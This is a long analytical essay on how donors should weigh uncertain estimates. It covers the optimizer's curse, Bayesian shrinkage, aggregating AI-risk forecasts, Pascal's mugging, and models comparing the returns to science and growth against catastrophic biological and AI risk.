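The curse is worst where the errors are largest. Suppose a donor is choosing among twenty grants, each of which would do 1 unit of good. Ten are well measured, with an error of 0.1, and ten are speculative, with an error of 10. On average, the highest estimate will be about 1.15 among the measured grants and about 16.4 among the speculative ones. A donor who funds the grant with the highest estimate will almost always choose a speculative one, and will typically believe it is more than ten times as good as any measured grant, although all twenty are equally good.

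Estimates for alignment research have larger errors than estimates for crop research, so a donor should expect to overrate the best-looking alignment grant by more than the best-looking crop grant. The same is true of a growth grant with distant aims.

### Shrinking an estimate towards a prior

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which they call "disciplined skepticism". Before looking at an estimate, the donor writes down a *prior*, a description of how much good grants of this kind usually do and how much they vary. The donor then moves the estimate towards the prior, and further if the estimate is rough.

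GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky applied this to philanthropy in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally* (2011). He compares a new restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with an older one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one more. He describes a beer website that gets the same result by adding ten imaginary reviews, at the site's average of 3.66, to each beer's real ones. Under that rule, three five-star reviews give a score of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give 4.70.

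Grants don't come with a count of reviews, so Karnofsky measures an estimate's reliability by the standard deviation of its error. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the formula for him. It assumes that both the prior and the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

Adjusted estimate = (m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, x is the estimate, and e is the standard deviation of its error. Suppose that grants do 1 unit of good on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A speculative grant has an estimate of 100 with e = 100, and a measured grant has an estimate of 3 with e = 1.

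Speculative grant: (1 + 0.01) ÷ (1 + 0.0001) ≈ 1.01

Measured grant: (1 + 3) ÷ (1 + 1) = 2

The measured grant comes out well ahead, although its original estimate was about 33 times lower. Independent evidence would help the speculative grant, because errors from unrelated sources tend to cancel out. Karnofsky also gives more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. But with this prior, the speculative grant would need about a hundred independent estimates of 100, all equally rough, to match the measured one.

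### When a few grants are enormously better

A normal prior with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 implies that hardly any grant does more than 5 units of good. A *lognormal* prior allows for far greater differences because it applies the bell curve to the logarithm of a grant's value, so each standard deviation multiplies the value rather than adding to it. If the base-10 logarithm has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the median grant does 1 unit of good, but about one in six does more than 10 and about one in 44 does more than 100.

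The formula now works on the logarithms. The speculative estimate of 100 has a logarithm of 2. If the error in that logarithm is also 2, the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. The adjusted logarithm is (2/4) ÷ (1 + 1/4) = 0.4, so the grant's median value is 10^0.4, or about 2.5. But the mean of a lognormal distribution is higher than its median, because the high values are much further from the middle than the low ones. The variance of the adjusted logarithm is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/4) = 0.8, so the mean is 10^(0.4 + 1.15 × 0.8), or about 21. The measured grant has an estimate of 3 and an error of only 0.1 in the logarithm, so its median and mean are both about 3.

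A donor who goes by expected value should therefore choose the speculative grant, though it is slightly more likely than not to do less good than the measured one. About 60% of its expected value comes from a 4% chance that it does more than 100 units of good, in which case the original estimate was too low.

The speculative grant scores higher mostly because of the prior. Under the same prior, a grant the donor knows nothing about has a mean value of about 14, so the speculative estimate raised the value only from 14 to 21. The measured grant scores low because measurement has ruled out its being one of the rare, enormously valuable grants. A donor who took this prior literally would fund a random, unexamined grant over one that reliably does three times as much good as the median. Karnofsky similarly objects that optimistic priors favour charities that disclose nothing about their work.

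The result also depends on how spread out the prior is. If the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5 instead of 1, the speculative grant's mean falls to about 2.4, again below the measured grant's, which is about 2.9.

### Where the prior comes from

The normal prior fits the record of philanthropy badly. A reader of *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Karnofsky's follow-up post, pointed out that this prior gives successes such as the eradication of smallpox a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Someone who held it should think it more likely that the eradication was a hoax. Toby Ord agreed in general with shrinking estimates but thought that even a lognormal prior was only an approximation for health programmes in poor countries. Some programmes do harm, which a lognormal distribution doesn't allow, and some save as much money as they cost, so the good they do per dollar has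 no upper limit.

A few enormous successes don't show that a speculative grant is likely to be one of them. Doctors had used smallpox vaccine for well over a century before the campaign that eradicated the disease, so the campaign's backers had good evidence that the vaccine worked. The best grants may include many whose effects donors could have measured in advance.

People who agree that values are lognormal can still disagree about the spread. David Barry, another reader of Karnofsky's post, started with an estimate that charities treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, can save a life for $100. He assumed that this was in the top 5% of what such charities achieve. The typical one then spends about $4,500 to save a life if the middle 95% of them span a factor of 10,000, as in the lognormal example above, but only about $260 if they span a factor of ten.

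A funder with many similar grants can estimate the spread from their results. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes two papers that did something similar, one by Smith and Winkler and one that the blogger co-wrote. Both used *hierarchical* models, which treat the options as members of one population and use data on all of them to estimate each one. Such models suit crop research better than alignment research, which has no record of averted catastrophes to use as data.

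Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) criticises the Bayesian remedy as a wrong-way reduction, which replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is no easier to solve. To judge one uncertain grant, a donor has to know how good all grants are. Karnofsky himself thought donors could seldom do the calculation properly. He used the formula mainly to show that rough estimates deserve large discounts, and relied on judgement to decide how large.

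Judgement also creates a risk of discounting twice. The writer who cut a calculated AI risk from 37.5% to 3.38% had already allowed for bias and missing factors. A donor who shrinks the 3.38% further because such estimates are usually too high may be counting the same reason again. In GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky knowingly accepts a further discount, arguing that an estimate based on weaker evidence should get less weight even if it already includes a Bayesian adjustment. This further discount can't be a correction for the optimiser's curse, because the Bayesian adjustment already corrects for it. It is closer to a preference for well-founded bets, which Karnofsky later developed into *worldview diversification*, the practice of dividing a budget among several outlooks instead of backing the one with the highest estimate.

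### Bates's 1.6%

The gap between mean and median also appears when people average over rival views of AI risk. Bates, a health economist, wrote *'Dissolving' AI Risk* for an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund's central estimate was a 15% chance that AI, once invented, would cause a catastrophe. Bates asked 42 people interested in the subject, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, to estimate the probability of each of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's premises. Multiplying the average answers for the six steps gave a risk of 18.7%.

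Bates then simulated 5,000 worlds by computer. For each one, the program picked one respondent's answer to each of the six questions at random and multiplied the answers together. One very low answer makes the product low, and no high answer can compensate, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. The risk was below 3% in just over half of the worlds, but 50% or more in about one in twenty. Bates summarised all the results with a single figure of 1.6%.

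That figure is a *geometric mean of odds*. To calculate it, one converts each probability to odds, averages the logarithms and converts back. This is a common way to combine several people's forecasts of the same event, but it gives much less weight to the few high-risk worlds than an ordinary average does. An employee of the FTX Foundation, commenting in a personal capacity, calculated that the ordinary average of the same results is 9.65%, six times Bates's figure.

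The commenter argued for acting on the ordinary average. Suppose you are equally likely to be in a world where your chance of winning a bet is 1% and one where it is 49%. Your overall chance of winning is 25%. If the bet pays $80 when you win and costs $20 when you lose, accepting it gains you $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds implies a chance of only about 9%, which would lead you to refuse.

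Randomly mixing the answers cannot lower the expected risk, because when a computer draws the answers independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages. Bates's result of 1.6% therefore depends on using a geometric mean to summarise the worlds. The earlier figure of 18.7% was higher than 9.65% because the "average answers" behind it were also geometric means of odds, as another reader noticed, and such means tend to exceed ordinary averages when most answers are high.

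Bates borrowed the method from a 2018 paper on the Fermi paradox by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who used it to estimate how likely it is that there are no alien civilisations. An average is misleading for that question. If there is an even chance of ten billion civilisations and an even chance of none, the average is five billion, but nobody should be surprised to see none. Somebody deciding whether to pay for protection against AI, however, wants to know the overall chance of a catastrophe, which is an average.

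Bates had only a weak preference for the geometric mean and cared more about the spread of results. One comment under the essay compares AI risk to a house that might catch fire. The risk is 50% a year if a bad electrician wired it and 1% if not. The owner should find out who did the wiring before buying insurance for a medium risk. Likewise, Bates wanted funders to spend more on learning whether AI is very dangerous or hardly dangerous. This is good advice if research can tell the two apart, but a spread of opinions doesn't show that it can. The spread also doesn't show that safety work has little value, because the respondents may have disagreed about the things that such work could change.

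The essay acknowledges other weaknesses. The method assumes that the answers to the six questions are unrelated, so the average is too low if several of them depend on one hidden fact. Bates also used only one model, in which every step has to happen for disaster to occur, and left out other routes to disaster.

### Tiny chances of vast gains

If a small chance of an enormous outcome can decide the calculation, an even smaller chance of a larger outcome might decide it too. In *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger demands $10 and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people. However unlikely the threat is, the stranger can name a number so large that paying has a higher expected value than refusing. By 2011, GiveWell had met numerous people who argued in much the same way for charities working to prevent extinction, saying that "any imaginable probability of success"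 was enough.

If we decide that the mugger is 99.99% likely to be lying, the mugger can offset this by multiplying the number of victims by 10,000. Karnofsky's formula prevents this when the claim's error grows with its size. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the mugger's claim X has an error as large as X, the adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so the mugger does worse by exaggerating.

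This again relies on a normal prior. In general, the outcome depends on whether probabilities fall faster than the stakes rise. A benefit ten times as large adds only a tenth as much to the expected value if it is a hundred times less likely, but twice as much if it is five times less likely, and in that case the largest possible benefits dominate. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson argues that our evidence about humanity's future supports a distribution with such heavy tails that its expected value is undefined. A theory that ranks acts by expected value alone would then imply that no real option is better than any other. Anyone who relies on astronomical stakes to defend AI safety has to address that possibility as well as Pascal's mugger.

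Philosophers use the word *fanaticism* for the view that a gamble with any chance of winning, however tiny, is better than a certain modest gain if the prize is large enough. In another paper, Wilkinson defends this view, partly because the alternatives are also hard to accept. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas use a series of trades to show why fanaticism is hard to accept. You start with one more year of good life for certain. You may trade it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then trade that for a hundred years at 99.9% of the previous chance, and so on. Each trade seems worth taking, but after 10,000 of them you have only about a one in 22,000 chance of living at all, though for an unimaginably long time if you do.

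Anyone who rejects the end result of these swaps must either reject one of them, turning down a tenfold gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. One way to avoid the result is to ignore any probability below a set threshold. But a government that ignored every risk below one in a million could ignore a thousand separate risks of one in two million, which together amount to about one in 2,000. Another way is to cap how good or bad an outcome can be. This blocks the mugger's argument, but near the cap it makes saving another billion people worth almost nothing. Even so, refusing to pay the mugger may be more reasonable than any theory offered to justify the refusal.

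The journalist Dylan Matthews objected to arguments that multiply a possible 10⁵⁴ future people by a tiny chance of saving them, since nobody can tell whether a donation lowers the risk of doom by 10⁻¹⁷ or 10⁻⁶⁶. In *Stop Adding Zeroes* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), Scott Alexander agreed that such arguments were bad but said that the AI risk movement didn't depend on them or use them very often. Yet an argument based on the figure of 10⁴⁵ lives that Greaves and MacAskill reproduce would have the same form if Δp, the donor's effect on the risk, were small enough.

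In Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, the philosopher David Thorstad criticises a related habit that he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit". When critics question a claim that longtermism depends on, its defenders sometimes reply that the claim must have at least a nontrivial probability, and that this is enough for their case. He thinks they should argue for the claim itself.

Ignorance alone can produce a probability that looks nontrivial. Suppose someone has no idea how large a risk is and spreads their belief evenly over every power of ten from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1. Their median estimate is 10⁻⁵⁰, but their mean is about 0.4%, and nine-tenths of that mean comes from probabilities above 10%. If the range starts at 10⁻¹⁰ instead, the mean is about 4%, so the choice of lower limit changes the answer tenfold. Thorstad is right, then, to ask for reasons behind a nontrivial estimate,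 though his opponents can ask the same of anyone who puts a claim at one in a billion.

### From the risk to the grant

The probabilities that people give for catastrophe from AI are far higher than those in Pascal's mugging. Even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration said 0.12%, or about one in 800. Bates thought 1.6% was uncomfortably high, and said that a volunteer told that donating bone marrow carried that risk of death would think very hard before agreeing.

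The chance that a particular grant prevents the catastrophe is much smaller. If the risk is 5% and $100 million reduces it by one part in 100,000, as in the earlier illustration, then Δp is one in two million. A donor who gave $1,000 of that money would account for a one in 200 billion chance of preventing the catastrophe.

Anyone's share in a large enough effort has a tiny chance of making the difference, so a figure like that need not be a Pascal's mugging. One vote rarely decides an election, and one donation rarely produces a cure. If donors ignored every chance below one in a billion, 100,000 people with $1,000 each would all refuse to fund a programme that one person with $100 million would support. It makes more sense to ask how likely the whole effort is to make a difference. If the risk is 5% and the whole field of AI safety removes a tenth of it, that chance is one in 200. If the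 risk is the sceptics' 0.12% and the field removes only a hundredth of it, the chance is about one in 83,000, which is small but well within the range of risks that people insure against.

An asteroid impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once in a hundred million years, so the chance of one in any century is about one in a million. Governments spent roughly $100 million on the search that ruled out an imminent one. The chance that this money would save humanity was therefore no better than one in a million, close to the Δp in the illustration, yet few people would call the search a Pascal's mugging. But astronomers could calculate the odds and knew that telescopes can find asteroids, while nobody has comparable evidence for the one part in 100,000.

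That fraction should therefore be discounted heavily. Forecasters have argued at length about how likely a catastrophe is, but have said much less about how much of the risk a given sum would remove, and donors mostly hear about that from people who want the money. Some grants will turn out to have left the risk unchanged or increased it. Bayesian adjustment defeats the argument that the stakes alone settle the matter, but Karnofsky has since agreed that it doesn't defeat the case for charities that work on existential risk.

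In the discussion under Karnofsky's 2011 post, Amodei argued that the main obstacle to work on future technological dangers was whether anyone could do anything useful about them yet. He thought most were poorly understood and far off, so the best protection was to promote "a politically, economically, and socially healthy world", which is close to the case for investing in growth. Ten years later he co-founded Anthropic. For AI, the obstacle he described is now smaller because researchers can test monitoring methods on existing agents, and so can measure the error in at least one of the guesses that make up Δp.

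## What growth and science return, and the risks they bring

The prosperity that Amodei once recommended as protection is also valuable in itself, and economists have far more data on the returns to research than anyone has on the returns to AI safety. Their estimates are high, but they depend on past trends continuing for decades and on whether the discoveries that raise incomes and improve health will also help someone kill people.

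### Cowen's case for growth

Most policies help some people and hurt others, and philosophers have no agreed way to weigh the gains against the losses. In *The Case for the Longer Term*, a summary of his book *Stubborn Attachments*, Cowen starts from a comparison where this disagreement hardly matters, because life in a much richer society is better for almost everyone, as life in Denmark is better today than it was in 1930. He concludes that we should choose whatever leads to that society, as long as the growth can last and nobody violates human rights to get it.

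Small differences in growth can make a society much richer over time. If two economies start out equal, one growing 2% a year will be about 2.7 times as rich after a century as one growing 1%. Cowen says that if the United States had grown one percentage point a year more slowly from 1870 to 1990, it would have ended up with Mexico's standard of living. He thinks people matter just as much if they live later, so the chance of a much richer future should have decisive weight in our choices.

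The argument for growth appeals to people with very different values. Cowen thinks someone who cares only about happiness has good but modest reasons to want more wealth once a society is comfortable. He expects rich societies to have more creativity, discovery and tolerance, so he thinks people who also value any of these have much stronger reasons. He admits that growth may be bad for animals because of factory farming.

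Cowen is humble about how to increase growth. He says economists have a fairly good idea of what damages growth but are much less sure what speeds it up. The best policy might have only a 2% chance of being right when each of its rivals has 1%. He recommends investing in good institutions because they are likely to be useful in many futures. The philosopher Agnes Callard replied that although his premises are radical, his advice comes close to telling people to carry on as they are. She added that if there were a way to sustain 4% growth, he would presumably tell us about it. Cowen protested that he would spend much less on the elderly and much more on the young, the opposite of what almost every rich country does.

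### A higher level or a higher rate

Callard's remark matters to a donor because incomes end up 2.7 times higher only if growth stays faster for the whole century. Few grants could keep growth faster for that long. If an economy growing at 1% a year has a single year at 2% and then returns to 1%, it will be about 1% richer in every later year than it would have been. Most successful research grants work more like this, and the gap may close altogether once somebody else would have made the same discovery, as with Edison's light bulb. An institution that kept making research more productive might raise the growth rate for longer, but a donor would need evidence of that before using Cowen's arithmetic.

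Compounding also adds less to well-being than to income. Joshua Kim, in the same exchange as Callard, asked why we should make our grandchildren even richer when they will be much richer than us anyway. Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so that each doubling of income adds the same amount. One such scale counts a year of healthy life at today's average income as 2, and a year at y times that income as 2 + ln(y). After a century, an economy growing at 1% a year has 2.7 times today's income and scores 3.0, while one growing at 2% has 7.2 times and scores 4.0. People in the faster economy have 2.7 times the income of those in the slower one but only a third more well-being. Cowen attributes this modest case for growth to people who care only about happiness.

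### What research returns on average

Getting a gain earlier can be worth a lot, even if it would have come anyway. In 2020 the economists Ben Jones and Larry Summers imagined that a country stopped all its research and development for a year. Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, explained their reasoning in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The country saves a year's spending on research. But if new technology makes incomes grow by about 2% a year, the country also misses a year of growth at some point, and is about 2% poorer in every later year than it would have been.

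Suppose research costs 3% of national income, and we count each later year's loss 5% less than the one before. A yearly loss of 2% of income then adds up to 2% ÷ 5%, or 40% of a year's income, about 13 times the 3% saved. In their estimates, Jones and Summers also allow for delays and for the other investment that growth requires. They put the average return at $4 or more for each dollar on cautious assumptions, and above $20 when they include benefits such as better health.

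These are averages over all research, and the next dollar may do less if the most promising projects already have funding. The method also leaves out any harm that new technology might do.

### Clancy's model

Clancy, who led grant-making on innovation policy at Open Philanthropy, told 80,000 Hours that he had at first thought faster science was obviously good, and was frustrated that some people didn't take this for granted. He then spent about a year checking whether he was right. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) compares a world that does science as usual with one that stops it for a year.

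The benefits are higher incomes and longer lives. Clancy attributes about half of America's 2% growth to new technology. He assumes that a year without science would cut technology's contribution from 1% to 0.75% for one year, leaving incomes permanently 0.25% lower. He bases this assumption partly on the share of patents that cite academic papers (26% in 2018) and partly on a survey of research managers. He also credits science with about 56% of the gains in life expectancy, so a year's pause would set medical progress back by about seven months.

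Nobody would notice either loss for a long time. A discovery takes about 20 years to become useful technology in a rich country. Judging by how far the world's average income and life expectancy lag behind those of rich countries, Clancy estimates that the benefits take another 54 years to reach the average person, for a total delay of 74 years.

Science also brings an earlier start to a *time of perils*, a limited period of raised catastrophic risk, after which risk falls if humanity survives. For Clancy, this period begins when biology is advanced enough for small groups to design viruses deadlier than any in nature. He puts its start at about 2038 and assumes that a year without science would delay it by a year. To estimate the danger, he uses forecasts from the 2022 tournament. The superforecasters' answers imply that the time of perils adds 0.0021 percentage points to each person's yearly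 chance of dying, and those of the 14 biosecurity experts imply 0.0385. Covid-19 added about 0.1 percentage points in 2021. The experts' estimate is therefore equivalent to a year like 2021 every two and a half years, and the superforecasters' to one every 48 years.

Clancy uses the term *epistemic regime* for a period in which past trends remain a useful guide, and he gives the current one a 2% chance of ending each year. Most of that, 1.6 percentage points, is the chance of AI that transforms society, and the rest covers other causes of extinction and breaks in economic trends. He assumes that once the regime ends, nobody can say whether an extra year of science long ago helped or harmed, so he leaves the years after that out of the comparison. This has the same effect as discounting the future by 2% a year, but his reason is ignorance about future people's circumstances, not a belief that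 they matter less.

In a simplified version of the calculation, a parent's child will be born just as the time of perils begins, and the parent can give up a year of science to delay that period by a year. If d is the added yearly risk of death, the delay spares the child that risk once. It also protects the grandchild, who will never be born if the child dies, so the delay is worth 2d lifetimes. The year of science would have improved the grandchild's life by 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through better health, or 0.386% in all. The two options are equally good when d is about 0.19%, so the parent should prefer the science if the added risk is smaller.

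The full model gives similar thresholds. The returns in this table are multiples of the benefit of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. They don't yet account for the risk of extinction.

| Added yearly risk of death | Return in the baseline model | Return in Clancy's preferred model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 331 | 69 |
| 0.0021% (superforecasters) | 326 | 68 |
| 0.0385% (experts) | 239 | 48 |
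| Risk at which the return is zero | 0.15% | 0.13% |

Clancy rounds his preferred return to about 70 in his summary and about 60 in his closing discussion. In either model, science remains worthwhile even with the experts' forecasts. In the baseline model, engineered pandemics would have to kill about one and a half times as many people every year as covid did in 2021 to cancel the benefits of science.

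The baseline return is nearly five times the preferred one, mostly because the two models treat population differently. In the baseline model, the world's population grows by 0.6% a year for as long as the regime lasts, and a year without science lowers that rate slightly but permanently. The difference compounds, so much of the return comes from large numbers of extra people living long after us. In the preferred model, the same number of people are born each year whatever happens to science, and medical progress slows as life expectancy approaches 120. The return then includes the benefit of preventing early deaths, but not of adding people to the population. The part of the return that comes directly from health falls from 175 to 25, and the part from income falls from 68 to 39.

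The preferred model fits population forecasts better, and it doesn't require a donor to treat failing to be born as a loss equal to dying. But it understates the return if extra people count, and Clancy suspects the truth is somewhere between the two.

### Seventy times what?

Clancy uses the logarithmic scale from Kim's grandchildren example, on which a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone living on $500 a year as to someone earning $50,000. A return of 70 is therefore about what a donor would get by giving the money to someone living on $700 a year.

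If saving a life costs $4,000, the figure Greaves and MacAskill use, and each person saved lives 50 more years, a dollar spent on bed nets does about 1,250 times as much good as a dollar given to the person on $50,000. That is about 18 times the return on an average dollar spent on science. Ordinary research funding would therefore fall well short of the $100 million growth grant supposed in Section 1, which could do as much good as the same sum spent on bed nets.

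Clancy's grants were meant to make science work better rather than to buy more of it. He gave 80,000 Hours an example with made-up numbers. The world spends about $360 billion a year on science. If $1 billion a year could make that spending 10% more productive, it would be like spending another $36 billion on science. At a return of $70 per dollar, that would be worth about $2.5 trillion, or 2,500 times the cost.

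By the same arithmetic, the billion would do as much good as bed nets if it made science 5% more productive. Below about 0.3%, it would do less good than paying for more science. Clancy's programme funded work such as finding better ways to choose which research to support, and experiments can measure the effects of some of this work. Until they do, the percentage is as much a guess as Δp is for a safety grant.

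### When extinction enters the sum

The returns in the table leave out the possibility that an engineered virus ends civilisation. Clancy infers from the tournament that the yearly chance of this during the time of perils is about 1 in 625,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 4,375 by the experts'. If faster science brings the perils forward by a year, humanity faces that risk for one more year and could lose everything that would have come after the current regime.

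To compare this loss with the benefits, Clancy measures the future in years of present world welfare, meaning the well-being of everyone now alive over one year. With the superforecasters' risks, his preferred model makes a year of science worth about 0.03 of such a year, or 11 days. Science stops paying when the extra risk of extinction, multiplied by the value of the future beyond the regime, exceeds those 11 days:

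Superforecasters: 0.03 × 625,000 ≈ 19,000 years of present world welfare

With the experts' risks, the benefits of science shrink to about 8 days and the threshold falls much further:

Experts: 0.0215 × 4,375 ≈ 95 years of present world welfare

The benefits of science are larger in the baseline model, so its thresholds are higher, at about 91,000 years for the superforecasters and 472 years for the experts.

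If civilisation has perhaps 600 or 700 years left, as Cowen thinks, faster science is worth the risk if the superforecasters are right, but probably not if the experts are. The risk is harder for a longtermist to justify, because even the lowest estimate that Greaves and MacAskill reproduce, 10¹⁴ future lives, amounts to about 900,000 years of present world welfare, far above the highest threshold. Someone who accepts that estimate and Clancy's assumptions has to argue that faster science doesn't raise the risk of extinction, or that it lowers it, because its effects on health and income aren't enough to justify the risk.

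Clancy prefers the superforecasters' figures, partly because participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower risks. The third of participants who worried most about AI also gave a 0.14% chance that an asteroid, supervolcano or other natural disaster would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, against 0.01% among the third who worried least. He takes this as a sign of general pessimism, which might lead people to become experts on catastrophe. He also points to Gary Ackerman's 2014 report, in which experts expected between 1.2 and 5.4 biological attacks from 2013 to 2022, depending on which end of their ranges one uses. There was apparently one.

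One attack is little evidence, and predicting colleagues well is a different skill from predicting events. Clancy's case for the superforecasters has also weakened since he wrote, because the participants' later accuracy was unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk.

He allows that he may be wrong and gives the experts a 25% chance of being right. Even if they are, he thinks there is a 50% chance that scientists have already published the dangerous knowledge, in which case slowing science would prevent nothing, and a 50% chance that faster science would reduce the danger by finding defences sooner. Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction.

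That 6% could still change the conclusion. A 6% chance of facing the experts' risk is equivalent to a risk of about 1 in 70,000, which lowers the threshold from 19,000 years of present world welfare to about 2,100. This calculation ignores the lives that faster science might save by finding defences sooner, so the true threshold could be higher, or there might be no threshold at all. Clancy doesn't make this calculation because he distrusts models that go so far beyond experience. He recommends pursuing faster science and safer technology as separate goals, with more weight on science. This is reasonable for a large institution with money for both, but it doesn't help someone decide where to spend the next million.

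### Why the model covers biology and not AI

Academic scientists still make most of the basic advances in biology, so grants that improve universities and public funding agencies will probably speed up biology. Companies outside that system make most of the progress in AI. Clancy therefore left AI risk out, so his figures don't measure how growth investment affects the chance of an AI catastrophe. AI enters his model only as the development most likely to end the current regime and as a tutor that might help amateurs make viruses.

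The two kinds of progress are not fully separate, as one of Clancy's examples shows. People who wanted better video games paid for the development of chips that do many calculations at once. Other people put enormous amounts of text online to share knowledge or to chat. The chips and the text made large language models possible, though hardly any of these people had such models in mind. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to keep them apart for more than a few years.

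A growth grant could affect AI in similar ways. Letting more scientists and engineers into a country will help its AI companies as well as its hospitals. Cheaper electricity will lower the cost of running both data centres and factories. These effects are probably small for any one grant, but so is any one grant's effect on the risk of catastrophe, and a longtermist has to compare the two.

### Getting through the danger faster

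Clancy's main calculation assumes that science can start the time of perils but cannot end it. With a 2% chance of ending each year, this period lasts 50 years on average, so starting it a year earlier adds about 2% to the total risk. To offset this, a reform that also made science better at defending people would have to reduce the yearly risk by about 2%, whereas a year of science normally reduces ordinary mortality by only about 0.26%.

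The conclusion can reverse if science also helps to end the danger. Suppose the dangerous period would run from 2038 to 2088, with the experts' 1 in 4,375 chance of extinction each year, for a total risk of about 1.1%. If all of science ran 10% faster during that period and the defences arrived 10% sooner, the danger would last about 45 years and the total risk would be about 1.0%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make this into a general argument. They begin with a world in which the yearly risk of existential catastrophe, or *hazard*, depends only on how advanced technology is. In a simplified form, with technology passing through a series of stages:

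Total risk X = h₁ × t₁ + h₂ × t₂ + …

Chance of survival = e^(−X)

Here h is the yearly hazard at each stage and t is the number of years the world spends there. Faster progress shortens each t without changing h, so X falls. For example, spending 50 years at a yearly hazard of 0.2% gives a 9.5% chance of catastrophe, while spending 25 years gives 4.9%. People living through the acceleration might see the hazard rise sooner and conclude that growth was making the world more dangerous, although the total risk had fallen.

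If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is eventually certain, however fast or slowly technology advances. Stopping technological progress doesn't help, because a world that stayed at today's level would have to live for ever with nuclear weapons and the other threats it already faces. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that people who want a long future should usually want faster progress.

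Their two most important assumptions are that the hazard eventually falls and that everything affecting it speeds up together. In their example of protection failing to keep pace, the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + t)², regardless of how technology changes. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the total risk X is 2 and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or about 14%. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, X has no limit and the chance of survival is zero.

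Alignment research could be a safeguard of this kind. If it depends on a few people having good ideas, a richer economy may not speed it up much, while AI companies can use extra money and computing power straight away. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about an early draft of the paper, raises Yudkowsky's related argument that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AI, and benefits more from extra computing power. If he is right, slower growth is safer.

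### Whether rich societies buy safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason to expect the hazard to fall. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and their lives become more valuable, so they are willing to give up more consumption for safety. In their model, new technology is always more dangerous unless somebody pays to control it, and a planner chooses how much to pay. The hazard rises while the world is poor, because the extra consumption is worth the danger, and falls once the world is rich enough. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution.

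Clancy lists some evidence that rich societies shift towards safety. Health takes a growing share of research spending, and the cost of complying with American safety, health and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. The US government greatly increased its funding for infectious disease research after AIDS appeared and again when it feared bioterrorism. During 2020, covid quickly became the subject of about 5% of new academic papers. This evidence is encouraging, but it mostly concerns dangers that had already hurt people or that governments had decided to prepare for.

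Assuming a planner is also a strong assumption. Companies and governments compete, and each gets only part of the benefit of being careful. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow that extreme policy failures could make acceleration dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that the danger from advanced AI depends partly on market structure and on institutions that affect how developers trade speed against safety. A society rich enough to want more safety may not get it if the leading companies would lose by slowing down.

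*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines a world run by transformative AI that does nothing to reduce existential risk. In one version, the yearly risk of extinction rises with the logarithm of consumption, so faster growth makes extinction more likely. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly as people get richer, a planner should accept very little of this risk, however much faster AI makes the economy grow. Trammell and Aschenbrenner need the same rapid fall in value to explain why rich societies pay for safety. So if they are right about why growth leads to safety, people who are already comfortable have little reason to risk their lives to get richer faster.

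### Dangers that come from trying something new

Some risks come from living with a technology and others from introducing it. Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, which would destroy the civilisation that draws it. Drawing faster brings any black ball out sooner but doesn't add black balls to the urn. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that when each experiment carries a fixed risk, faster progress leaves the total risk unchanged, and that stopping permanently could lower it by avoiding later experiments.

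Haste can make each experiment more dangerous. If a company releases two powerful AI models a year instead of one, and has less time to test each, the yearly risk might quadruple rather than double. The same number of models would then carry twice the total risk. In a newer version of their paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that faster growth increases this kind of risk when the yearly hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. But they add that the safest growth rate is above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk. In their later abstract (2025), they say this rate "may easily be high".

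A case for positive growth doesn't imply that the present rate is too low or that growth grants are the best way to reduce risk. *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* includes the objection that people worried about AI mostly want to spend more on safety at the current rate of growth, which would lower the peak of the risk curve rather than get past it sooner. It adds that the argument for speed may fail if the peak is high enough, as it might be with AI. A donor's alternative to funding growth is usually a grant that tries to lower the hazard directly and leaves the growth rate about where it was, rather than a campaign against growth.

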